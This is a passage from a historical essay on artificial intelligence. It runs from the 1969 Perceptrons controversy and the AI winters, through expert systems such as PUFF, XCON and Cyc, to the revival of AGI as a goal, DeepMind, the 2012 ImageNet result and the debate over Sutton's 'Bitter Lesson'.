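H. D. Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, answered in 1970 that people are bad at these tasks too. Nobody can see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd or even number of dots, and the cover of *Perceptrons* showed two patterns whose connectedness is almost impossible to judge by eye. This is a good defence of the perceptron as a model of human perception, which is what Rosenblatt wanted. It is a weaker defence of the perceptron as a useful machine, and Rosenblatt himself had worried about separating figures from their backgrounds. Block's stronger point was that the simple perceptron was meant only as a first step.

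Minsky and Papert proved very little about networks with more layers. They offered an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", but called confirming or rejecting it an important research problem and allowed that somebody might yet find a powerful learning theorem. The judgement was wrong, since multi-layer networks later succeeded. Although the book had left the question open, many readers took it as proof that the whole approach had failed. Olazaran argues in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy* (1996) that this reading took hold because it helped to legitimise symbolic AI, which by then had its own institutions and system for allocating resources.

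### Who had already left

According to the usual account, the book killed neural network research. Papert wrote in Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?* that the standard history gives him a part in a romantic story with echoes of a fairytale. The dates don't fit the usual account very well either.

Bernard Widrow ran one of the main neural network groups, at Stanford University. He told Olazaran that his team "tried, and tried, and tried" to train networks with several adjustable layers but never succeeded. By about 1965 he was moving to adaptive filters, which adjust themselves to remove interference from a signal. These filters worked, and they used the learning rule that he and his student Marcian Hoff had devised for neural networks. The same rule was later used in modems and in equipment that removes echoes from telephone lines. Widrow saw *Perceptrons* as good mathematics about machines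 much simpler than the ones he had been building.

A second group, at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), gave up at about the same time. Its money was running out, and its members could not train more than one layer either. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, and started work on Shakey, a mobile robot that used symbolic methods to plan its movements. Rosenblatt carried on with perceptrons in growing isolation until he died in a boating accident in 1971.

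The book therefore cannot have driven out Widrow or the SRI group, who had left years before it appeared. Its arguments might have contributed, though, because Minsky had been making them in public since the late 1950s and had been a consultant to the SRI group. Olazaran treats the book as the final push in a crisis that was already well advanced.

Funding also pushed researchers towards symbols. The Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) provided about 75% of American funding for AI in the ten years from 1964, according to a study by J. Fleck that Olazaran cites. ARPA preferred to concentrate its money on a few centres, above all MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, where the leading symbolic researchers worked. This gave them and their students the best access to computers, while the SRI group had no computer for simulations until 1964. Charles Rosen, who led that group,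 said it took one and a half to two years to sell the robot project to ARPA, partly because some of the people he had to convince disliked perceptrons. Doubts about neural networks also affected what was published. Feigenbaum and Feldman left them out of their 1963 collection on the grounds that progress in them was "barely discernible".

Olazaran goes further than this evidence requires. He starts from the view that technical superiority never settles a scientific controversy, because people decide what counts as superior during the controversy itself. But his own interviews suggest that a technical failure mattered a great deal. Researchers who liked neural networks and had good reason to continue left because they could not train a second layer. ARPA's funding choices probably do more to explain why so few people stayed to work on that problem. Symbolic AI also had many unsolved problems,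 but ARPA paid researchers to keep working on them.

### Dreyfus and Lighthill

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared symbolic AI to alchemy in a 1965 paper for RAND, and expanded his case in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. He argued that people mostly think without following rules, because their bodies, needs and long familiarity with the world let them notice what matters in a situation. A programmer who tried to write this ability down as rules would need more rules for when to apply the first ones, and so on without end. If Dreyfus was right, adding rules would never produce general intelligence.

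Dreyfus's argument is much weaker against a machine that learns without explicit rules. It did not persuade symbolic researchers to give up symbols, but it may have changed what they worked on. In lecture slides, the historian Thomas Haigh credits Dreyfus, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum and other critics with part of the field's shift in the 1970s from methods of reasoning towards ways of representing knowledge.

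The most famous attack came from James Lighthill, a British applied mathematician. McCarthy writes in *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Brian Flowers, the head of Britain's Science Research Council, requested Lighthill's report to help the council decide which AI projects to support. Haigh writes more bluntly in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important in the country. If so, the council had made at least part of its funding decision before Lighthill made his argument about AI.

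Lighthill presented his survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. He supported practical automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed the work, especially on robots, that was supposed to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence.

One of Lighthill's main reasons was the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies as a problem grows. If a program has 30 options at each step, a ten-step plan has about 590 trillion possible versions. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need almost 19 years, and an eleventh step would raise that to about 560 years. Lighthill thought this was why programs that did well on small puzzles failed on realistic problems. Programmers could reduce the search by adding their own knowledge of a subject,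 but the program then worked only for that subject and lacked the hoped-for generality.

Symbolic researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and they used heuristic search to deal with it. Lighthill argued that this did not scale up, and mathematics gave him some support. When AI researchers applied new techniques for measuring the difficulty of problems, they found that many of their central problems were "NP-complete" or worse, meaning that no known method solves every case without the time growing explosively. But this limit concerns the hardest cases, and a method that handles many of the others can still be useful.

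The council published the survey with responses in the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). The psychologist Stuart Sutherland wrote the longest response and defended AI as basic research in its own right. Roger Needham, Christopher Longuet-Higgins and Michie added shorter comments. In a separate review, McCarthy observed that Lighthill said he had no previous acquaintance with the field and named many researchers but no specific papers.

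British funding for AI fell despite the replies. The cuts were deepest in robotics, including the work at Edinburgh on Freddy, a robot with a camera and a mechanical hand.

### Cuts in America, and whether there was a winter

American funding cuts began before Lighthill wrote his report. In 1966 a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA published a damning review of machine translation, and American funding for that work dried up. ARPA's spending stopped growing in the late 1960s, during the Vietnam War, and officials began to examine the military value of the research they funded more closely. Congress, worried about the military's influence over universities, then barred the agency from funding research without direct military relevance. Shakey lost its ARPA funding in the 1970s.

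Lighthill may have encouraged American officials to ask harder questions, but Haigh thinks it is unclear whether criticism of one British laboratory could have caused an international collapse. Congress would probably have restricted ARPA even if AI had been going well, because it was concerned about military influence in general.

Many histories call 1974 to 1980 the first AI winter. Haigh disputes this, citing the membership of SIGART, the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978. The association's total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

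These figures are strong evidence that interest in AI did not fall, but weaker evidence about funding, because joining a group costs far less than building a robot. Both accounts can be largely true. The few laboratories that had depended on generous ARPA contracts suffered, and their members wrote most of the memoirs. Meanwhile, AI research spread to many universities that had never had such contracts. Haigh uses the term "AI winter" only for the collapse of the late 1980s.

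### Promising too much

When neural networks became popular again in the 1980s, many researchers looked back on the perceptron as a warning. In 1988, one of them blamed Rosenblatt's "overselling" for a long setback and called exaggerated claims a danger to avoid at all costs.

Rosenblatt's headlines made him enemies, but they cannot be the whole explanation. Simon promised at least as much, and symbolic AI received generous funding for years after his forecasts. Exaggeration could even help a project. Minsky's line about Shakespeare and greasing a car comes from a *Life* magazine article that quoted him as saying a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. Rosen thought the article contained a lot of rubbish, but he was pleased with the notoriety it brought Shakey, and Olazaran suspects it helped the group get money.

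The evidence better supports a narrower lesson about the danger of confusing specific programs with general intelligence. The historian Jon Agar, whose study of the Lighthill report Haigh draws on, shows that AI researchers blurred the two, which let them present a narrow success as a step towards a thinking machine. It also let Lighthill treat the failure of particular techniques as a failure of the general project. The blurring was especially dangerous because early AI had few products to sell and depended on a small number of sponsors. Computer scientists in other fields, such as graphics and databases, also made optimistic forecasts in this period, and Haigh notes that those fields eventually surpassed them.

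## Expert systems and the second collapse of funding, 1980 to 1993

After the funding cuts of the 1970s, symbolic researchers again won large sums with a more modest kind of program, the expert system. It uses a specialist's knowledge, usually stored as if-then rules, to do part of the specialist's job. Companies and governments spent heavily on expert systems in the 1980s, but by the early 1990s most of the firms built around them had failed.

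### Knowledge before reasoning

Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford University was the main advocate of expert systems. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (1977), he argued that a program's ability to solve problems comes mostly from its specialist knowledge, and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. He wrote that programs "must be knowledge-rich, even if they are methods-poor".

This broke with the earlier hope that a good enough general search method would work on almost any problem. Feigenbaum pointed out that human experts are weak outside their own subjects. A chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert algebraist. His other evidence was DENDRAL, a program he had begun in 1965 with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg to work out the structure of molecules from laboratory data. In 1967 people told him that it sounded like good chemistry and asked what it had to do with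 AI. Ten years later Papert was also saying that the fundamental problem was how to represent large amounts of knowledge.

If Feigenbaum was right, a generally intelligent machine would need an enormous amount of knowledge, and somebody would have to collect it. Experts cannot simply write down what they know, because they are unaware of some of it. Feigenbaum's solution was the "knowledge engineer", who took an expert through many specific cases, turned the answers into rules, ran the program and brought its mistakes back to the expert.

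### How a chain of rules reaches a diagnosis

Feigenbaum's group built a system called PUFF with the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. It diagnoses lung disease from breathing tests and has 55 rules. Rule 31 finds strong evidence of emphysema, a disease that destroys the air sacs in the lungs, if four conditions hold:

- The airways are at least mildly obstructed.
- The lungs are at least mildly impaired in passing gas into the blood.
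- Total lung capacity, measured in a sealed cabinet, is at least 110% of the predicted value.
- The proportion of air left in the lungs after breathing out is at least 10 points above the predicted value.

PUFF uses backward chaining, starting from a question and working back to the data. To find the type of disease, it looks for rules whose "then" part names a type, and one of these is Rule 31. It must then establish all four of the rule's conditions. For the patient whose results Feigenbaum prints, it can check two of them directly: lung capacity is 127% of the predicted value, and the leftover air is 21 points above. The degree of obstruction is not a measurement, so PUFF has to look for other rules that conclude it.

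Three measurements bear on obstruction, and they disagree. Two of them indicate "moderately severe" with a certainty of 0.7 each, and the third indicates "severe" with a certainty of 0.9. PUFF borrowed its reasoning program from MYCIN, an earlier system for infectious diseases, in which each new piece of evidence closes part of the remaining gap to full certainty. The first 0.7 leaves a gap of 0.3, and the second closes 0.7 of that gap:

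0.7 + (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.91

"Moderately severe" therefore scores higher than "severe", 0.91 to 0.90, though either would satisfy Rule 31. PUFF also grades the transfer of gas into the blood, which is only 48% of the predicted value. All four conditions now hold, so the program reports emphysema with a certainty of 0.9.

The third condition illustrates what the expert contributed. A second method measured the same patient's lung capacity at only 83%, probably because it misses air trapped behind blocked airways. A rule that referred only to "lung capacity", without specifying the method, could have gone wrong.

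On 150 new cases, PUFF agreed with the expert about 90 to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a difference of one degree of severity counted as agreement. The group had needed less than 50 hours with the expert. This is impressive, although agreement shows that the program imitates the expert well, and the expert could be wrong.

The reuse of MYCIN is good evidence for Feigenbaum's claim, since the same reasoning program did a new job once it had new rules. But the job suited the program, because lung diagnosis involves few measurements and few possible answers, so simple chaining is enough. PUFF's success is weak evidence of how much reasoning a machine would need to plan a research project or run a company.

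### What companies and governments paid for

The most famous commercial system was XCON, originally called R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital sold computers in thousands of combinations of parts. XCON checked each order and worked out which cables, cabinets and other components it needed. Histories often say that it saved Digital $40 million over six years, but others say $40 million a year. The savings were probably real, but these estimates differ too much to be a good guide to the value of later systems.

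By 1985 companies were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI, mostly on their own AI departments. New firms such as Symbolics sold them LISP machines, expensive computers designed to run the programming language most American AI researchers used. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) complained of "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art" and used case studies to draw up guidelines for choosing suitable applications.

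Governments had joined in by then. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could converse, translate languages, interpret pictures and reason. Its engineers planned to do this with many processors carrying out logical deductions in parallel. Histories usually put the planned budget at $850 million, and the ministry seems to have spent about half of that. The engineers built working parallel machines, but these still lacked the promised abilities when the project ended in the early 1990s. Ordinary computers had meanwhile become so fast and cheap that there was little demand for specialized ones.

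The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which DARPA (formerly ARPA) ran from 1983 to 1993 at a cost of about a billion dollars. DARPA wanted to develop several AI technologies and then combine them in military systems, including a self-driving vehicle and an assistant for fighter pilots. The vehicle completed some slow test drives before DARPA dropped it. A program for planning the movement of troops and supplies did much better in the Gulf War of 1991, and DARPA's supporters claimed that it repaid everything the agency had ever spent on AI. Britain set up the £350 million Alvey programme, and the European Economic Community started the ESPRIT programme.

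It is doubtful how much of this money came from a belief about intelligence. *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (Galanos, 2023), a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with AI specialists in Britain, quotes a researcher who remembers the fear that Japan, which had already taken over the markets for hi-fi systems, motorbikes and cars, would take over computers next. Feigenbaum had encouraged that fear in a popular 1983 book about the Fifth Generation. Governments must have thought that AI could work, or they would have let Japan waste its money, but trade rivalry better explains why so many of them funded it within two years of one another.

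### Cyc and the missing common sense

Douglas Lenat took Feigenbaum's claim furthest. He thought expert systems failed outside their subjects because they lacked common sense, the many things that everyone knows and nobody bothers to write down, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. He often cited a skin-disease program that diagnosed measles when given a description of a rusty car. His remedy was to write this common sense down, and he expected a program with enough of it to learn the rest by reading.

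Lenat began this project, Cyc, in 1984 at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, which American computer companies had formed to compete with Japan. In 1986 he estimated that it would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. Cyc became a separate company in 1994 and found some paying customers, but the software never learned to read well enough to replace the people typing in its knowledge. Later estimates put the total at around 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, about 120 times the rules and nearly six times the labour that Lenat had estimated.

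Cyc is the most direct test yet of the idea that general intelligence consists mainly of knowledge that people can write down, and the result counts heavily against it. Dreyfus had predicted this kind of trouble with written rules. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, later used the history of AI to argue more generally against building human knowledge into machines. Cyc's defenders could always reply that it still did not have enough rules. But Lenat's original estimate could be checked, and the project continued for decades after passing it.

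### The panel of 1984

In August 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel in Austin on whether the boom would end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the published transcript, contains no prediction that pessimism would spread from researchers to the press and then to funders. Popular histories attribute that prediction to two of the speakers, Roger Schank and a man named McDermott.

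Drew McDermott of Yale University (not the John McDermott of XCON) opened by describing a worst case. He imagined that within five years the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse because its vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation would come to nothing, every start-up would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. He said some people already called this the "AI Winter". He did not think even a milder version was very likely.

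Schank, also at Yale, called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He was afraid of big business, because large companies were setting up AI groups with people who had read a book on the subject. When these groups disappointed, he expected the companies' presidents to complain directly to the Secretary of Defense. John McDermott, who was also on the panel, doubted that disappointment would cost researchers their funding. The customers he met were cautious, and he thought those who had hoped for too much would just become better informed.

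Ron Ohlander, speaking for DARPA, expected a "shakeout" among the makers of machines and expert systems but thought government funding would hold up or grow. When someone in the audience recalled that DARPA had once cut off research on understanding speech, he said the chances of that happening again were "nil".

Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about DARPA, his own agency. Jack Schwartz took over its computing office in 1987 and sharply cut funding for expert systems, which he considered little more than clever programming. Schank was right that many corporate groups would disappoint, but the DARPA cuts seem to have resulted more from Schwartz's own judgement than from complaints by company presidents. Drew McDermott's worst case came closest to what happened, although he had offered it only to start the discussion. The blog post *Selected Quotes from "The Dark Ages of AI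 Panel Discussion"* (2019) found that much of the transcript matched the feelings of AI researchers 35 years later.

At the height of the boom, there was little evidence that expert systems were succeeding. When an audience member asked for examples of working systems other than R1, John McDermott named several but admitted he did not know how widely their owners used them or how much money they saved.

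### Why the systems and the machines failed

The market for LISP machines collapsed in 1987, and an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared in about a year. Companies such as Sun Microsystems were selling general-purpose workstations that ran LISP about as well for less money, and ordinary desktop computers were catching up. The specialized hardware would probably have failed even if expert systems had succeeded, because customers could have run them on the cheaper machines.

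Expert systems were brittle, meaning they worked well on familiar cases and failed absurdly on others. PUFF's rules, for example, describe diseases. If the breathing tube leaked, a program with only those rules would presumably look for a disease that fit the faulty readings, whereas a doctor might check the tube.

Upkeep was expensive because rules affect one another. PUFF had only 55 rules, but its expert was sometimes surprised by wrong diagnoses that followed logically from rules he had approved. There are 1,485 pairs among 55 rules, and almost 50 million among 10,000. Most pairs never interact, but somebody has to find the ones that do. XCON grew to more than 10,000 rules, and Digital had to change around half of them each year as its products changed.

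These systems also did not learn. A junior doctor who misreads a test can improve without help, but a knowledge engineer, often with the expert's help, had to make every correction to an expert system. Feigenbaum's method therefore took little work for a small, stable subject, but more as the subject grew or changed. Any attempt to reach general intelligence by the same route would face both problems.

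Another panellist, B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University, had warned about part of this in 1984. He said people saw a few working systems and concluded that "all it takes is more of the same", with 30,000 rules or faster machines. He thought researchers still had weak theories of what knowledge is and weaker ones of how to use it. He also thought expert systems suited problems that need a lot of knowledge and very little problem solving. Many companies had such problems, and rule-based programs survived inside ordinary business software, where people stopped thinking of them as AI.

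### A name to avoid

Some people were dropping the term "AI" before the collapse. A man from one of America's fifty largest companies told the Austin panel that his group of four was trying to stop using it and was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" to keep expectations down. In Britain, the Alvey programme called its AI work "intelligent knowledge-based systems". One of the researchers Galanos interviewed recalled that people in AI hated the name but still took the money, and he attributes the name to the lasting effect of the Lighthill report.

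The avoidance lasted into the 2000s. Another interviewee, who finished a master's degree in 2000, could choose to have it called "artificial intelligence" or "informatics" and chose "informatics" because "artificial intelligence" sounded so old-fashioned. A third tried to sell an AI-run investment fund in 2007 and 2008 and found even rich and experienced investors very hard to convince.

Research changed along with the vocabulary. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in the mid-1980s, it had competing teams run their systems on the same recordings, and a government standards agency counted the errors. A sponsor could judge this work without having any view on whether machines could think. In the 1990s, Ben Goertzel found that talking about human-level AI did a researcher's reputation more harm than good. The interviewee with the investment fund also saw his AI department merge into a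 larger one around 1999. Statistical methods took over, and people frowned on his work on evolution-inspired programs. He did not resent the statisticians' success, but thought the field had lost some of its variety.

Some of this narrowing began during the boom. Schank complained in 1984 that expectations were too low. He said AI had once meant trying to make machines intelligent, but now it was easier to join a start-up than to do science, and new students might think that a PhD meant building another expert system. Someone from DARPA had told him that the agency had more research money than researchers to spend it on. Schank was running companies of his own at the time, so he was hardly an outside critic, but his complaint suggests that the collapse was not the only cause of the loss of ambition.

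### Whether "winter" is the right word

Galanos interviewed 25 specialists between 2017 and 2019, when AI was fashionable again, and gave most of them comic pseudonyms. Many admitted to exaggerating to win grants. "Dalia Virtualia", who works on robotics and virtual environments, said researchers "have to overpromise or they don't get funded". She described a psychologist who wanted to use a small desktop robot with autistic children. His colleagues warned him not to promise speech recognition, because it did not yet work on children's voices, but the university's internal reviewers wanted him to promise it anyway. Another researcher said his group won money for one project and spent it on another, since nobody checked.

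A specialist in conversational AI described the system differently. She said that reviewers for Britain's main engineering research council objected to overselling, and that she liked the council for it. The incentive to exaggerate therefore seems to depend on the funder, and may be strongest where reviewers cannot tell what is feasible. By this time, the name "AI", which researchers had once avoided, had also become an advantage in funding proposals. A construction engineer told Galanos that reviewers would reject a proposal for "traditional machine learning" because it did not say "AI".

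Galanos calls the AI winter a "convenient fable". He argues that AI is a bundle of techniques, many of which kept improving while the name was out of favour. Important work on neural networks appeared in the late 1980s, but the researchers mostly did not call it AI. He thinks the usual story exaggerates the disappointments as much as promoters exaggerated the promises, and that the metaphor wrongly implies that winters must return like seasons. One interviewee, who was a student and then a research assistant in an AI department in the early 1990s, had not noticed the supposed second winter.

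That memory is weak evidence, because students rarely see a department's accounts. Most of the interviewees also came from around a single robotics centre, and all of them either still worked in or near the field or had retired from it. People who lost their jobs at Symbolics in 1987 and never returned to the field might well describe a winter. Even Haigh accepts the term for this period. Galanos's argument is much stronger against the idea of a regular cycle than against the fact that companies failed and DARPA cut its spending. It also means that counting projects labelled "AI" will exaggerate the fall, because many researchers had changed the label and carried on.

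## How the goal of general intelligence and neural networks came back, 1997 to 2019

Between the late 1990s and 2019, general intelligence as a goal and neural networks as a method both became respectable again. A small group on the edge of the field revived the goal, while a few university researchers, most of whom had other aims, kept neural network research going.

### A new name for the old goal

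The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in a 1997 paper on war, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, but the phrase did not catch on. In the paper, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland wrote that AGI and molecular manufacturing had implications far beyond what Pentagon planners then imagined.

Ben Goertzel independently adopted the same phrase around 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on machines with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He emailed friends for a better one, and recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested the phrase. In a later interview, he thought it might have been another friend, Peter Voss. Goertzel did not want the term "strong AI" because it implied that everyone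 else's programs were weak. Philosophers also used that term for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

The new name distinguished the group's work from the narrow research that had followed the second collapse of funding. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007), in *Artificial general intelligence*, wrote that AGI research differed from "run-of-the-mill" AI because it aimed to engineer general intelligence "in the short term". They and their contributors shared this goal but used different methods. Pei Wang, another early member, writes in his online overview *Artificial General Intelligence* that human-level AI was becoming "less taboo" in these years, though still far from popular.

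### What DeepMind's founders believed

Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. According to Legg in *From academia to industry*, they wanted to create agents with general intelligence by combining machine learning with systems neuroscience, the study of how networks of brain cells work together.

Legg had already defined what he was looking for. In 2007 he and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor, described intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and gave a formula for it:

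intelligence = the sum, over all environments, of 2^(−K) × V

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes that environment. An environment with a K of 10 has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a K of 20 has a weight of about one in a million. Simple environments count for more, but an agent must do well in complicated ones too to get a full score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no procedure can find K in every case.

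The definition fits DeepMind's early choices closely. It scores an agent by reward, as reinforcement learning does, and games provide many environments with built-in scores. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and had designed video games. In his neuroscience doctorate, he found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, had trouble imagining new scenes as well as remembering old ones.

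DeepMind's first famous program learned to play Atari video games from the screen pixels and the score. It used a form of temporal difference learning, which Richard Sutton had developed in the 1980s. In Patel's 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton explains the idea with chess. The player keeps an estimate of its chance of winning and learns whenever that estimate changes, without waiting for the end of the game. Suppose the estimate is 50% before the player captures a piece and 65% afterwards. The rise rewards the capture, and the player also moves its estimate for the earlier position a tenth of the way towards the new one, to 51.5%. Over many games, credit spreads back from the winning positions to the moves that led to them.

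In the Atari program, a neural network made the estimates. The program stored past moves and trained the network on random samples of them, which DeepMind's researchers compared to the way the hippocampus replays experiences. The version they published in 2015 used the same design and settings for all 49 games and reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. But the team trained a separate network for each game, on the equivalent of about 38 days of play, while the tester had about two hours of practice. The program scored nothing on Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player must do many things correctly before earning any points.

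Patel relayed a similar objection to Sutton from the philosopher Toby Ord, who had observed that MuZero, a later DeepMind program, was a general method for training specialised agents. Sutton replied that DeepMind had not been trying to make one agent play all the games. That may be true, but Legg's definition concerns the range of a single agent, so the game results were much better evidence for reinforcement learning than for progress towards AGI.

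Many researchers considered the founders' goal eccentric. Legg has recalled that anyone who talked about general AI at the time risked looking delusional. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson describes Hassabis stalling on stage in August 2010 before saying "AGI". He may just have been nervous, because the audience was friendly. The conference was for people who expected technology to transform the world, and one of its founders, Peter Thiel, became an early investor in DeepMind. Elon Musk also invested, and Google bought the company in early 2014.

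Legg told TIME that he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and how dangerous it could be, to see how they reacted. This probably favoured applicants who shared the founders' belief, or at least did not find it ridiculous.

### The researchers who stayed with neural networks

Bernard Widrow and others had given up on neural networks in the 1960s because they could not train hidden units. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a solution, backpropagation. They replaced each unit's all-or-nothing threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight slightly changes the output. The training procedure can then work backwards from the error to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to it.

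Suppose the output should be 1 but is 0.6, an error of 0.4. A hidden unit connects to the output with a weight of −2, and its curve has a slope of 0.25 at that point. Multiplying the three gives 0.4 × −2 × 0.25 = −0.2. The negative sign means the hidden unit was too active, so the procedure lowers the weights on its active inputs.

This worked well for networks with few layers and badly for deeper ones. The slope of the usual curve was never more than 0.25, so with weights of about 1, an error signal passed back through ten layers would shrink to less than a millionth of its original size, and the early layers would hardly learn. By the late 1990s many researchers preferred support vector machines, because these could not get stuck in a poor solution and did well on the small data sets of the time.

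Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio kept going anyway. LeCun had some practical encouragement, because banks were already using his networks to read cheques. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) agreed to fund a programme on neural computation that Hinton led from Toronto. LeCun and Bengio joined it. The budget was reportedly well under a million dollars a year, but it let a scattered group meet regularly. In 2007 a leading machine learning conference rejected their proposal for a workshop on deep learning (the training of networks with many layers), so they held an unofficial one nearby with CIFAR's support.

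Sutton also found a position in Canada, joining the University of Alberta in 2003, during what he calls an AI winter, while he was seriously ill with cancer. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says he kept working on reinforcement learning mostly out of habit. He was probably being modest, but people sometimes persist with an idea for reasons other than having better evidence than their critics.

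CIFAR's money probably helped most by keeping experienced researchers and their students working on neural networks until conditions improved. The money alone did not cause that improvement, which also required fast chips and large data sets that other people had made for other purposes.

### The ImageNet contest of 2012

The data came from Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues, who paid online workers to label millions of photographs for a collection called ImageNet. In an annual contest, programs learned from 1.2 million of these images and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses for each image, and the organisers counted an error if all five were wrong. The winner in 2011 had an error rate of 25.8%.

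In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a deep neural network from Toronto that reduced the error rate to 15.3%. It made about 42% fewer errors than the runner-up, which used older methods and scored 26.2%. The other methods had hardly improved that year.

The network had 60 million parameters and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards made for video games. It was a convolutional network, a design LeCun had developed, in which the same small pattern detectors scan the whole image. A detector that learns to recognise an ear in one corner can find ears anywhere in the image. Krizhevsky and his colleagues also used units with a slope of 1 whenever they were active, so the error signal faded much less as it passed back through the layers.

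Hinton was right about deep networks but partly wrong about how to train them. In 2006 he had revived interest in them by training one layer at a time before training the whole network. The winning entry skipped the layer-by-layer step, and researchers soon found that they rarely needed it when they had plenty of labelled images.

Most researchers in the field changed their minds within a couple of years, much faster than in earlier disputes. The contest organisers had chosen the test, and rivals could train similar networks themselves. In this case, people mostly came to believe in the method after seeing the result, but getting that result took a few people who already believed in it.

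### The argument of "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew on successes like this one to argue that general methods that use more computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

His reasoning starts from the falling price of computation. A typical research project is too short for the fall to matter much, so researchers treat their computing power as fixed and try to improve their programs by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But the gains level off, and the added knowledge complicates the programs in ways that make it harder for them to use more computation. Eventually a method based on search or learning overtakes them.

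Sutton gives four cases. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Search also succeeded in Go twenty years later, in programs that learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract, and deep learning then became the standard approach with even less built-in knowledge. In vision, networks that learned their own features replaced methods that relied on features designed by people.

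He writes that using human knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other", but that in practice they compete for researchers' time and loyalty. He told Sequoia Capital that AI needs "fancy algorithms" that improve with more computation, so he does not claim that buying more chips is enough. The 2019 essay does not mention language models or forecast AGI.

### Brooks's reply

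The roboticist Rodney Brooks answered within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that the human effort had only moved. People had designed convolution so that networks would not have to learn that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, labelled the training images, and worked out a suitable network for each problem. Brooks thought the networks still needed more built-in knowledge. One network for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not do this, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white.

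Brooks wanted to count the total cost of a method, including electricity. He wrote that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and that chips were improving more slowly than before.

Brooks's argument about human effort is strong against the popular version of the lesson, in which computation does everything, but weaker against Sutton, who had mentioned convolution himself and wanted people to build in methods of discovery. The two mostly disagree about what counts as a method of discovery and what counts as built-in knowledge. A commenter on Brooks's post suggested a useful test, which is whether built-in knowledge rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution passes this test for most photographs, but the commenter admitted that other such constraints are hard to find.

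Brooks also warned that training was becoming too expensive for individuals and even large university departments, and called this unsustainable. He was largely right about the universities. But companies went on to spend far more than they had in 2019, so the approach has lasted longer than he expected.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

LLM developers often cite the lesson to justify scaling, but Sutton told Sequoia Capital that LLMs are both a positive and a negative example of it. They turned huge amounts of computation into ability, but they also depend on human-written text, which is in finite supply. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs.

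Sutton's deeper objection is that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what will happen. An agent that predicts a door will open and finds it locked can correct its model of the world. An LLM's weights stay fixed after training, so it learns nothing lasting from such a surprise. He also thinks predicting text is not a real goal, because the prediction does not affect what comes next.

Patel replied that developers already train LLMs with reinforcement learning, and that one such model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He asked why learning from experience could not begin with an LLM. Sutton answered that mathematics is a special case, because a program can calculate the consequences of a step, whereas it has to learn how the physical world behaves. He accepted that starting from human knowledge could work in principle, but said it had always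 turned out badly in practice because people found it hard to abandon that approach.

That answer uses the bitter lesson to predict that LLMs will fail, so it is only as convincing as the lesson. The progress of LLMs trained with reinforcement learning since 2025 makes the answer look weaker, but doesn't resolve his point about fixed weights.

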